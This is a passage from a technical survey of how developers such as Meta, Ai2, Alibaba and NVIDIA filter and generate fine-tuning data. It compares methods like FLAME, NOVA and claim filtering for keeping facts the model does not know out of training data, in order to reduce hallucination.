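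Meta then scored the data for quality. It kept an example if the reward model placed it in the top quarter, or if Llama 3 gave it full marks for accuracy, following instructions and presentation. The two scores often disagreed. Neither measures knowledge, and Llama 3 could easily give full marks for accuracy to a false statement it had learned as true. To remove near-duplicates, Meta grouped similar conversations and favored those with the highest product of quality and difficulty scores.

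When Meta kept only code responses with perfect scores for correctness and style, benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed too many of the hardest prompts. Results recovered after Meta revised some of the rejected responses until they passed. Dropping every example that contains a fact the model does not know could also remove too many hard prompts, because questions about obscure facts are often harder.

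### Tülu 3: keeping the strongest writer's answer

Ai2's Tülu 3 models start from Llama 3.1 base models. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that Ai2 generally kept existing responses written by people or by frontier models such as GPT-4o. If a prompt had no response, or only one from a weaker model, GPT-4o wrote a new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs for one set of synthetic coding problems. Ai2 also removed empty responses, responses with information about models or their developers, and data that overlapped with its test sets.

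The rule makes sense if the goal is accuracy, but it also favors answers from the models that know the most, which are more likely to contain facts the trained model doesn't know. Ai2 used the same 939,344 examples to train models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. After SFT, the smaller model scored 29.3% on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, and the larger one scored 48.6%. A filter based on what each model knew would have given them different data.

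Ai2 chose datasets by training Llama 3.1 on candidate mixtures, then adding or removing whole datasets according to benchmark scores, including PopQA. This could reveal a dataset that badly damages recall, but not which of its responses are responsible.

As Ai2 increased the amount of SFT data, average performance improved but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell. The cause is unclear. Unknown facts in the data could have contributed, but about half the examples are math or code, which contain few facts about the world. Removing Ai2's synthetic math, coding and instruction-following data raised the 8B model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 48.9, while removing real users' conversations with GPT-4 lowered it to 45.2. The opposite result would be more likely if unknown facts were the main cause.

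Becker and colleagues ran a more direct test by training Qwen 3 4B on Tülu 3 data as well as on Open Assistant. The supported share is the percentage of atomic claims that a fact-checking system confirmed, excluding refusals. WildHalu's questions cover 500 real-world subjects, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Training data | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Supported claims in biographies | Supported share, biographies (%) | Supported share, WildHalu (%) |
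|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 76.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 1 | 2,689 | 34.4 | 79.1 |

The much larger Tülu 3 dataset gave slightly better results on WildHalu and slightly worse ones on biographies. The model trained on it made roughly 7,800 claims about people, compared with 14,100, but about two-thirds were still unsupported, and it almost never refused to answer. So training on carefully chosen responses, many from a stronger model, did not stop a small model from making unsupported claims in biographies.

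### Olmo 3: fitting data to the model's abilities and identity

Ai2 used stricter filters for Dolci, its data for Olmo 3. It ran code against test cases, used programs to check whether responses followed formatting instructions, and removed examples with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or unclear licenses. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote most of the new responses for math and code. In the data for the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, responses from GPT-4.1 replaced older ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

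Some of the filters depend on the identity and abilities of the model being trained. Ai2 removed responses that mentioned other developers or their models' cut-off dates, since Olmo 3 shouldn't claim to be someone else's model. It also removed or reduced requests that Olmo 3 can't fulfil, such as generating an image. None of the SFT filters that Ai2 describes matches the data to what the model knows.

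The correctness checks also work best on tasks that depend least on facts. A program can confirm that code passes a test or that a response has three paragraphs, but it can't confirm that a conversational answer about history is correct. Prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations, make up about 14% of the non-reasoning SFT data, and many responses to such prompts depend on stored facts.

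### Reusing the same answers for other models

Once a dataset is public, other developers train different base models on the same responses. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes a separately pre-trained model whose developers trained it on the full Tülu 3 mixture for two epochs with the default Tülu 3 8B settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports reusing Dolci for experiments that include Qwen 3 models. Its filter removed only examples with missing or invalid messages, which cut the dataset from 2,152,112 examples to 1,944,341.

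*EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a European model, describes adding a synthetic dataset from NVIDIA, which includes general-knowledge questions and answers that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 generated. The facts in those answers come from models with different pre-training data from EngGPT2's.

Each of these developers would have to test its own model to find out which facts the model does not know. Becker and colleagues made that easier for Open Assistant by releasing the outputs of every step of their recall test, including the claims and questions.

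### Qwen3: filtering out visible guesses

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models learned to reason from responses by QwQ-32B. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first removed questions whose answers were hard to verify and questions that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer without reasoning. QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining question. Human annotators assessed the responses when QwQ-32B kept failing on a question. Alibaba rejected responses with wrong final answers, substantial repetition, mixed languages or contradictions between the reasoning and the summary.

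It also rejected responses that "clearly indicate guesswork without adequate reasoning". This filter detects guessing only by QwQ-32B, which wrote the responses. If QwQ-32B knows a fact and states it plainly, the response passes, even if the trained model can only reproduce the fact by guessing.

The difficulty filter could make the problem slightly worse. Among factual questions, removing those that a 72-billion-parameter model answers immediately would discard the best-known facts and leave the more obscure ones. The effect is probably small here because Alibaba selected mostly math, code, logic and science problems. If applied to general knowledge, the filter would favor the obscure facts that Ghosal and colleagues found worse for training.

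### Nemotron and other 2026 recipes

Several outside models wrote the SFT data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists GLM-5 for chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 for math and GPT-OSS-120B for competitive programming, among others. For GPU code, NVIDIA compiled each candidate, checked its numerical results and kept the fastest correct version. For translated safety data, it translated each example back into English and dropped those whose similarity to the original was below 0.8, which removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language.

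For chat, GLM-5 generated several responses to each prompt, and NVIDIA's reward model selected the best. This selection may favor responses with more facts. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 notes that model judges tend to prefer longer responses. In a fifth of the response pairs Ai2 built with a GPT judge, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Longer responses usually make more claims, and each added claim may be one the trained model doesn't know.

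NVIDIA also uses similar data for models of different sizes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes science responses that GPT-OSS-120B wrote and a judge model checked for format, faithfulness to the original request and consistent reasoning. NVIDIA followed its Nano recipe for Ultra's science data.

Two shorter descriptions fit the same pattern. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports removing repetition, harmful content, personal information, unnatural mixing of languages and overlap with benchmarks, which left 871,000 examples. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on responses by GPT-OSS-120B. In addition to the paper's main method, filters check the responses for length, structure and repetition. The length filter depends on the trained model, but only because it uses that model's tokenizer to check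 that the text fits.

The table compares the filters in the five longest descriptions. A dash means that the step does not appear in the developer's main description of its SFT data.

| Model | Correctness | Quality | Deduplication | Difficulty | Facts the trained model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Runs code, checks math answers | Reward model or Llama 3 scores | Groups similar conversations | Counts a prompt's intentions, Llama 3 ratings | Probe adds refusals, but doesn't filter other data |
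| Tülu 3 | – | Keeps answers by people and frontier models | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 | Runs code, checks format instructions | Removes repetition and unsuitable topics | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 | Checks final answers | Removes repetition and visible guessing | – | Drops questions an older model finds easy | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Compiles and tests some code | Reward model for chat, judge model for science | Coding problems | Balances coding problems | – |

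### Copying a stronger model

Developers train models on answers from stronger ones because this works well for many skills. Meta found that its 8B and 70B models improved significantly at code when trained on a larger model's output. Training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could hurt. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on responses from larger ones and got better results than with its full four-stage process, using a tenth of the computing time.

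In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the results were competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models had learned its style but not its factual accuracy, as the imitation argument predicts.

Today's small models are much better, but the gap between teacher and student remains large. On MMLU, the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 scored 52.8%, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 83.6%. MMLU is multiple choice, so guessing alone gives about 25%, and the two models probably differ more in what they could write unaided. Becker and colleagues' experiment with Tülu 3 didn't isolate the effect of GPT-4o's answers, but it suggests that Gudibande and colleagues' warning still applies to biographies.

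Ai2 has suggested that copying can improve knowledge. It says the smaller Qwen 3 models beat Olmo 3 7B on knowledge tests mainly because they learned from Alibaba's largest model. The published scores give only weak support for this. Qwen 3 8B leads Olmo 3 7B Think by 7.6 points on MMLU (85.4% against 77.8%), but its base model was already about 10 points ahead before any of this training. Ai2 and Alibaba measured the base models separately, so that comparison is rough. On PopQA, which tests recall more directly, the finished models are almost level, at 24.3% and 23.7%.

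Training on another model's responses can also stop improving reasoning. When Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think further on responses by Qwen3 32B, performance got worse. Ai2 takes this as a sign that the model had little left to learn from imitation. Facts the model did not know could have contributed, but Ai2 did not test for this. The responses were still useful when Ai2 paired each one with a worse response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better one.

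### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

Alibaba and NVIDIA also use on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the response and a teacher scores each token. In NVIDIA's version, the signal for a token that the student has written is

signal = log p(token | teacher) − log p(token | student)

A positive signal makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

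Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student outputs "Washington" as Benedict's location. It gives that token a probability of 0.3, while the teacher, which has learned the answer, gives it 0.001. The signal is about −5.7, so training discourages that output. "Hubbard" would get a strongly positive signal, but only if the student generated it. If the student gives "Hubbard" a probability of 0.0001, it would generate it about once in 10,000 attempts.

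The student is therefore trained much less to state the unknown fact than it would be under SFT, where the target response contains "Hubbard" every time. But it doesn't necessarily learn to express uncertainty. A teacher that knows the answer will rarely write "I'm not sure", so the student may also get a negative signal for writing it.

A teacher with the same knowledge as the student would avoid much of this problem. NVIDIA's approach is closer to this, because several of the specialized teachers it describes started from versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the student model. Their factual knowledge should mostly match the student's, and they add skill at tasks such as software engineering. Alibaba's teachers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, were much larger than most of their students. Neither developer reports whether on-policy distillation changed how often its models invented facts.

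### Answers that draw on search results

Some model-written responses take their facts from documents the model retrieves during the task. NVIDIA's SFT data includes about 21,700 examples in which GPT-OSS-120B searches a collection of documents, opens them and finds the evidence before it answers. Training on these examples is much safer than training on the final answers alone, because the facts appear in the text before the model has to state them. This teaches the model to look up a fact and report it, which it can do without having learned the fact.

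Relying on search works only if the model learns to search when its own knowledge falls short. For part of Olmo 3's search data, Ai2 had GPT-5 select questions that require a search. GPT-5 could judge that a question about a fairly well-known town needs no search, even though a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't know the answer. On a sample from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B answered 3.3% of the questions without search tools and 79.2% when it could search and browse.

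Meta's data for Llama 3 had a similar weakness. To discourage needless searches, Meta added easy math problems and factual questions that were answered directly even though the model was told it had tools. These examples are useful when the model knows the fact, but otherwise they train it to guess when a search would have found the answer. A curator could fix this by testing the trained model on each question and adding a search wherever it fails.

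### Knowledge tests before reinforcement learning

Developers already test the model they are training on individual questions when they choose prompts for reinforcement learning. Alibaba required problems to be "learnable" for the model at that stage and as challenging as possible. For experiments with Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 filtered the prompts using the version of the model that reinforcement learning would start from.

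One of Ai2's filters closely resembles SliCK. Ai2 took prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data, had GPT-4.1 extract reference answers from the responses, and sampled eight answers to each prompt. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the reference, then discarded prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.8. For factual questions, this would remove many facts that the model never gets right and many that it always gets right, leaving the partly known facts that worked best in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. However, the sampled answers came from a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, so the filter measured that model's ability rather than Olmo 3's. Ai2 used the selected prompts for reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, and not to clean the SFT responses.

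Developers have a practical reason to test prompts for reinforcement learning first. In Ai2's method, if every sampled answer to a prompt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from it and the computing time is wasted. An unknown fact in SFT data causes no such obvious failure, so training appears to be working normally. Developers who have tools to sample and grade answers for reinforcement learning could also use them on SFT data, though they would first need to split long responses into claims.

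### Rules about uncertainty and undisclosed data

Developers of closed models also publish rules for how their models should handle uncertainty, but these rules cover the models' behavior, not their training data. OpenAI's 2024 draft of its Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is a sensible standard for behavior, but using it to choose target responses would have the same flaw as using LAION's ranking of replies, because it favors a correct answer even if the model never learned the fact.

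A company could train a model to follow that ranking by removing unknown facts from its instruction data, by adding refusals as Meta did, or by rewarding honest uncertainty in reinforcement learning. The ranking doesn't show which of these methods OpenAI used, or whether it checked its SFT data against each model's knowledge.

Open-weight developers can leave important steps out of their reports too. Becker and colleagues tested a later release of Qwen 3 4B that had been through Alibaba's full training process. It refused 243 of the 500 biography requests, while the same base model refused almost none after SFT on Open Assistant or Tülu 3. It still produced 6,100 supported claims, more than either of those models. None of the SFT filters in Alibaba's 2025 report explains these results. Alibaba may have added refusals to the data or rewarded them during reinforcement learning, and it may have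 changed its methods for the later release.

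## Replacing answers with the model's own

A developer can keep another writer's facts out of the training data by sampling responses to each prompt from the base model and training on those instead of the human-written ones. This method doesn't require testing individual claims, because it assumes that the model's own output stays within what the model knows.

To get usable answers, the developer first shows the base model a few prompts with good responses. The developer then leaves these examples out of the training data, so the model learns to give the same kind of answers without them.

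### What a model can learn from its own output

Suppose the target responses come from a distribution q, and the model in training gives them the probabilities p. The average SFT loss is then

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the responses, or how inherently unpredictable they are, and training can't change it. Training can only reduce the KL divergence, by moving p towards q. When people write the responses, q includes facts that the model doesn't know, so training has to move the model towards them. If the model wrote the responses itself under exactly the same conditions, q and p would be identical and it would have nothing to learn.

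In practice, the two differ. The examples in the prompt make q look like an assistant's answers, which is the difference the developer wants the model to learn. Developers also tend to sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words even likelier. Lin and colleagues and *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* both use 0.7. At that temperature, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.6 would appear in about 64% of samples if the right answer had the remaining 0.4, so training on the samples would make the model slightly more likely to give the wrong answer.

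Kaplan and colleagues tested a form of self-distillation that also keeps a model close to its earlier predictions, but it does this by penalizing changes in those predictions while the model trains on answers it did not write.

### The biography pilot

Lin and colleagues first tried the idea on biographies. They chose 500 people and had Llama 2 Chat 70B write example biographies of five of them. With those examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 2 7B wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495. The same model then wrote a second set with passages from Wikipedia in the prompt, which let it use facts it had never learned. Lin and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each set and tested both on biographies of 183 other people.

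They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with examples and Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
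| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on the biographies written with Wikipedia | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring its more accurate biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with Wikipedia to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with Wikipedia were much more accurate than the model's own, but training on them made the model less accurate than training on its own did. For SFT the gap is only 2.2 points, or about two extra false facts per biography, and it comes from a single run with each dataset. The DPO result is harder to dismiss. The rejected biography in each DPO pair is what the model would write from its own knowledge, so training pushes the model away from what it knows and towards details it has no basis for.

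SFT on the model's own biographies didn't make it more accurate than prompting it with examples (37.9 against 39.1). This fits the formula, since unfiltered samples carry no information about which of their claims are true. Scoring the biographies against Wikipedia and preferring those that scored higher adds that information, and this method gave the best result of any training method in the pilot.

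### FLAME: the model's answers for factual prompts only

Most instruction data is more varied than biographies, and a base model is a poor guide to how an assistant should tell a joke or handle a vague request. Lin and colleagues therefore designed FLAME to replace only some of the human responses. They used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, each with its top-ranked human response:

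1. Train a model on all the human responses in the ordinary way.
2. Ask this model whether answering each prompt requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia.
3. For each prompt labeled factual, find the five most similar prompts in the dataset, show them to the base model with their human responses, and sample ten responses.
4. Train the base model on the sampled responses for the factual prompts and on the human responses for the rest.

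About a third of the prompts (1,013) counted as factual. These included a request for a brief history of coffee and one for help with a cubic equation, which depends more on method than on factual knowledge. A question about what went into creating the assistant was labeled non-factual and kept its human answer, although a truthful answer would depend on facts.

Lin and colleagues compared the result with standard SFT on three sets of factual prompts. Alpaca Fact contains the 241 prompts that the model labeled factual in Alpaca Eval, a general test. FAVA contains 141 prompts from several sources. The win rate is the share of 805 Alpaca Eval responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to the standard model's. The figures in brackets are the numbers of correct and false facts per response.

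| Test | All human responses | All from the model | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 50.0 | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| Biographies | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 48.5 (19.6 / 20.6) | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) |
| Alpaca Fact | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 42.0 (17.5 / 28.4) | 41.4 (18.3 / 27.7) |
| FAVA | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 53.3 (18.3 / 24.2) | 54.2 (19.3 / 22.4) |

FLAME raised the biography score by 4.8 points with no loss in instruction following. The number of false facts fell by 27%, and the number of correct ones by only 6%. The score on FAVA didn't improve, since the model made fewer correct claims as well as fewer false ones.

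The base model scored 53.1 on biographies with examples in its prompt. Standard SFT lowered that score by 8.4 points, and FLAME recovered a little over half of the loss. FLAME still scored below the base model, although the base model also gave fewer correct facts (15.3).

The labels seem to matter somewhat. When Lin and colleagues ignored them and trained on a random mixture of human and sampled responses to every prompt, the win rate was 47.6% and the biography score was 48.4. With 805 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by two points, so the ranking of these versions is less certain than the gap in false facts between FLAME and standard SFT.

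### Separating the writer from the filter

FLAME trains on whatever the model writes, true or false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests whether filtering that text first helps, and whether the same filter works equally well on text from Wikipedia.

The experiment paired each of two text sources with each of two filters. The text about each subject came either from Wikipedia, which the paper calls gold data, or from ten samples of the model's own writing. The researchers split the text into atomic claims. The external filter kept claims that MiniCheck, a small checking model, judged Wikipedia to support, so every gold claim passed by definition. The internal filter, a probe on the model's hidden states, kept claims that the model appeared to believe. Another model, Llama 3 8B, then joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, the target response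 became a refusal.

The probes rejected more claims than MiniCheck did, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate. To control for length, the researchers counted the surviving claims in all four versions of each text and cut all four to the lowest count. They also trained on the model's own text with claims kept at random.

The table gives results for Mistral 7B Instruct on biographies of 932 people who were not in the training data.

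| Training text | Filter | Supported claims (%) | Claims per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | External | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia | Internal | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| The model's own | Random | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| The model's own | External | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| The model's own | Internal | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

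The random filter tests FLAME's assumption most directly, and the result doesn't support it well. Mistral's own text, with no attempt to remove errors, was no better for training than Wikipedia's. Across three models and three subject areas (biographies, plot summaries and medical terms), randomly filtered text from the model beat gold text in six of nine cases and did worse in the other three.

The model's own text gave much better results after filtering, and with the internal filter it gave the highest accuracy in all nine cases. Wikipedia text also gave better results when the probe removed claims the model didn't seem to believe, as the imitation argument predicts.

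More surprisingly, the probe beat the Wikipedia check on the model's own text. Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in Mistral's probe-filtered biographies, yet training on them gave better results than training on claims that were all supported. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. If the model guesses a birthplace correctly, the Wikipedia check keeps the claim, and training on it gives the model more practice at guessing birthplaces. A probe that detects the guess will remove the claim.

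The other likely reason is vagueness. When the filters disagreed, the claims that passed only the probe tended to be shorter and less specific. For George Washington, the claim that his mother remarried passed only the probe, while the claim that he was born at Popes Creek Landing passed only the Wikipedia check. A model trained on vague claims will write vague claims, which are harder to get wrong. One biography from the trained model reads, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

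Two annotators rated 100 of the new biographies for detail, ignoring accuracy, and both gave full marks to 37% of them. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that Mistral made around 18 correct claims per request before this training and around 6 after it. Some of that loss comes from the length control, which cut every training text to match the shortest version, so a developer who skipped this step would probably lose fewer correct claims.

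### How far the filtering results can be trusted

The internal filter depended on outside evidence. The researchers trained the probes on claims that MiniCheck had checked against Wikipedia, then used both again to score the finished models. A probe could therefore succeed partly by learning which kinds of claim MiniCheck accepts. MiniCheck also makes mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 83% of a set of biography claims.

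All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the text they generate reflects both what they know and any tendency to guess that they picked up in earlier training. The experiment tests a way to repair a finished assistant, and a base model might respond differently.

The comparison between sources also suffers from a difference in training length. The paper reports training for ten times as many steps on the gold Wikipedia text, because there was only one such text per subject, compared with ten generated ones. Taken literally, this means that training repeated each Wikipedia text about a hundred times as often as each generated one. Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on unknown facts does far more damage than short training, so some of the advantage of the model's own text may come from the shorter runs. Comparisons between filters on the same source don't have this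 problem.

Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. Mistral reached 68.6% on biographies after training on its own probe-filtered plot summaries, but it refused 44.5% of requests. Training on medical terms gave 56.8%.

On TriviaQA, a set of short questions, the source of the answers mattered much more than the filter. Mistral's accuracy was 68.3% before training and 44.2% after training on the correct answers. After training on its own answers, its accuracy was 72.9% with the external filter and 71.0% with the internal one, a difference well within the variation between runs. The models trained on their own answers also declined about a fifth of the questions, which probably raised their accuracy.

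### Later tests of FLAME

Becker and colleagues applied FLAME to Qwen 3 4B, again with Open Assistant, and found no benefit. The model scored 33.4 on biographies after FLAME and 34.1 after standard SFT. On WildHalu, the set of varied real-world subjects, both versions scored 74.4. Judging from their percentages, the model made slightly more unsupported claims after FLAME than after standard SFT (about 9,800 versus 9,000 on biographies and 2,900 versus 2,500 on WildHalu), while the number of supported claims hardly changed.

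In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters. They wrote their own code because Lin and colleagues had released none. The full method, which adds preference training, scored 54.2 on biographies, compared with a published 47.9, and they count the factuality gain as reproduced. But its win rate against the standard method was 37.7%, compared with a published 51.2%, so they did not reproduce the finding that FLAME preserves helpfulness. They had to use different reward models and a different judge, which could explain some of the differences. These figures also combine both training stages, so they don't show how much replacing the target responses contributed.

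The result on Qwen could be due to how little a small model knows. Llama 2 70B could write biographies in which about half the claims were true, while barely a third of Qwen's claims were true after standard SFT. If a base model knows little about a topic, replacing a human answer with its own may swap a true fact it doesn't know for a false one it doesn't know either, and training on either one gives it practice at guessing.

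FLAME may also have had a smaller loss to reverse in Qwen. Standard SFT lowered Llama 2 70B's score on biographies by 8.4 points, but the comparison by Becker and colleagues doesn't include Qwen before SFT, so it is unclear whether Qwen's score fell as much.

Becker and colleagues also trained differently from Lin and colleagues, who sampled ten responses per factual prompt and used a learning rate of 0.000001. Becker and colleagues appear to have sampled one response per prompt, which the model then saw in each of five epochs at ten times that learning rate. This could matter when the model is guessing. Ten samples might place Benedict in six different states, and training on all of them would leave the model about as unsure as before. Training five times on a single sample with the answer "Texas" would teach it to answer "Texas". Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy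 to test by varying only the number of samples.

Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues report repeating these training runs, so a drop of 0.7 points on Qwen means very little. The original gain of 4.8 points is harder to explain by chance.

The Qwen result fits the filtering experiment better than it fits FLAME's original gain. Mistral's own text was about as good as Wikipedia's until the researchers filtered it, and Becker and colleagues raised their biography score from 33.4 to 36.7 by removing sampled claims that Wikipedia didn't support. A model's own writing is a reasonable starting point for training data, but it doesn't reliably reduce hallucination without a filter.

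### Errors that sampling can and can't reveal

A model's own response can be wrong because the model guessed or because it has stored something false, and these errors need different checks. Guesses usually vary, so a developer can find many of them by sampling several responses and looking for disagreement. This method misses stored errors because they come out the same way every time.

One Open Assistant prompt quotes a verse and asks which song it is from. The human answer is "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. When Becker and colleagues asked Qwen 3 4B five versions of the question, all ten answers named "Beautiful Day" by U2. Under FLAME, the target response would probably also name U2, and a consistency check would pass it. A probe might pass it too, since the model appears to treat it as true. Only outside evidence, such as the human answer that FLAME discards, would reveal the mistake.

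A base model can also copy facts from the examples in its prompt into the sampled responses. FLAME picks the human responses to the most similar prompts as examples. If one example gives a computer's release date and the new prompt asks about the same computer, the "self-generated" response may contain a date the model never learned. Choosing examples on unrelated topics would reduce this risk but might also produce worse answers.

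### What the model leaves out

A method that relies on what the model already knows will work badly where the model knows little. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* points out that a model with no knowledge of a field would learn only to decline questions about it. It also raises a fairness concern, because a model that knows less about people of a certain gender or race could learn to refuse requests for their biographies more often.

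Even when the model knows a subject well, a sampled response can omit known facts that a human writer would have included. For example, it might make only three of the eight points the model could have recalled.

The tests so far don't show a large loss of information from replacing answers with the model's own. After FLAME, Qwen 3 4B produced 5,066 supported claims in its biographies, compared with 5,061 after standard SFT. But biographies are an easy test, because almost any true fact about a person belongs in one. The loss would probably matter more in an answer about a medicine, where a model may know about a dangerous interaction but not mention it unless its training data includes answers that do.

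## Removing or rewriting the claims a model does not know

A model's own answers can leave out facts that it knows. A curator can avoid this by keeping the original responses and removing only what the model doesn't know, either by dropping whole examples or by editing them. Dropping examples is simpler, but when responses are long it also discards many claims the model knows. Of the 3,467 Open Assistant responses that Becker and colleagues tested on Qwen 3 4B, only 1,134 had no unknown claims. Dropping every response with an unknown claim would discard two-thirds of the responses to remove 13% of the claims.

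### Selecting whole examples

Knowledge Consistent Alignment (KCA), an early selection method that Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether the model in training has the knowledge behind an instruction. A stronger model writes a reference text and multiple-choice questions about that knowledge. If the model in training fails the test, the curator can discard the example, add the reference text to the prompt, or change the response to a refusal. Multiple choice is a lenient test, because a model can recognise an answer that it couldn't produce.

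Zhong and colleagues tested Knowledge-aware Data Selection (KDS), a 2025 method, on medical data. Instead of giving the model an exam, KDS samples its answers and compares them with the reference answer and with each other. It then selects good and varied examples from among the examples with little conflict.

NOVA makes the same two comparisons on general instruction data to measure familiarity, but it also ranks every example by quality. To rate quality, Si and colleagues trained a small model on 3,751 Alpaca examples that experts had revised. They averaged each example's familiarity and quality ranks, then trained on the top 5%, 10% or 15% of examples. At 5%, this keeps about 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples.

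The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained on a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4. Nuggets is the best of three rival selection methods at this size. It favours examples that, when placed in the model's prompt, help it with other tasks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 judges the model's answers to 80 general questions. The claim counts are estimates based on the published scores and response lengths.

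| Training data | FActScore, biographies | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 64.3 |
| Nuggets, top 5% | 47.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 66.2 |
| Quality only, top 5% | 43.7 | – | – | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only, top 5% | 55.6 | – | – | 48.6 |
| NOVA, top 5% | 50.5 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 64.6 |

The three models with claim counts answered every request, so refusals don't inflate their scores. NOVA's model made more correct claims and fewer false ones than the model trained on all the data. The Nuggets model made more correct claims than NOVA's, but also a third more false ones.

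Part of NOVA's gain over the full dataset may come from shorter training, which Gekhman and colleagues found limits the harm from unknown facts. Three epochs on 5% of the data take about 490 weight updates, compared with 9,750 for the whole dataset. But selecting by quality alone, with equally short training, gained only 1.8 points, and selecting by familiarity as well gained another 6.8.

Another result suggests that the familiarity score measures something real. At a temperature of zero, the ten sampled responses are identical, so they can't show whether the model is unsure. Si and colleagues got a score of 43.6 with that setting, almost the same as with no familiarity score.

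NOVA also raised scores by 5 to 9 points on questions that came with retrieved passages, where stored knowledge should matter much less. A model with less practice at guessing may stick more closely to the passages, or NOVA may select data that is better in some other way.

Selecting by familiarity alone gave the best FActScore but made the model's general answers much worse, probably because the filter favors examples with predictable responses. A model asked ten times for a capital city can match the target response every time, but ten attempts at a poem or an essay will almost never all match. A dataset of the most familiar examples would contain many simple questions and few open-ended tasks. Adding the quality score brings back some of the harder tasks but lowers factual accuracy by 5 points.

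The method also worked on other base models. With the original Alpaca responses, selecting the top 5% raised the biography score from 38.6 to 43.6 for the first Llama 7B and from 40.3 to 49.1 for Qwen 2 7B. With the GPT-4 responses, it raised the score for Llama 3 70B from 53.7 to 60.9. The 70B result is useful because a larger model knows more and so might have gained less.

### Editing one answer in three ways

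An Open Assistant user asked what dark matter is. A person answered that it is a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. Qwen 3 4B consistently gives 27% instead. Three editing methods treat the human answer differently.

UNIT-cut, by Wu and colleagues, starts from the human answer. A language model splits it into claims, and each claim gets a CCP score based on the base model's token probabilities. Since Qwen is more likely to output 27%, the claim about 85% should score as uncertain. If it falls in the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, UNIT-cut removes it. A language model then writes a new answer from the remaining claims, keeping their order. The human answer stays unchanged if no claims are removed, and is replaced with an apology that gives no information if all of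 them are.

Evidence Rewrite, by Becker and colleagues, starts from the base model's answer, as FLAME does. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the prompt needs factual knowledge. If not, the human answer stays.
2. The base model writes an answer, then a version twice as long with new facts.
3. GPT-4o mini splits the longer version into claims.
4. A search finds five Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-4o mini decides whether they support it.
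5. GPT-4o mini writes an answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too few remain.

Qwen would probably write that dark matter makes up 27% of all matter, and the Wikipedia check should remove that error. The correct figure can appear in the result only if Qwen happens to write it.

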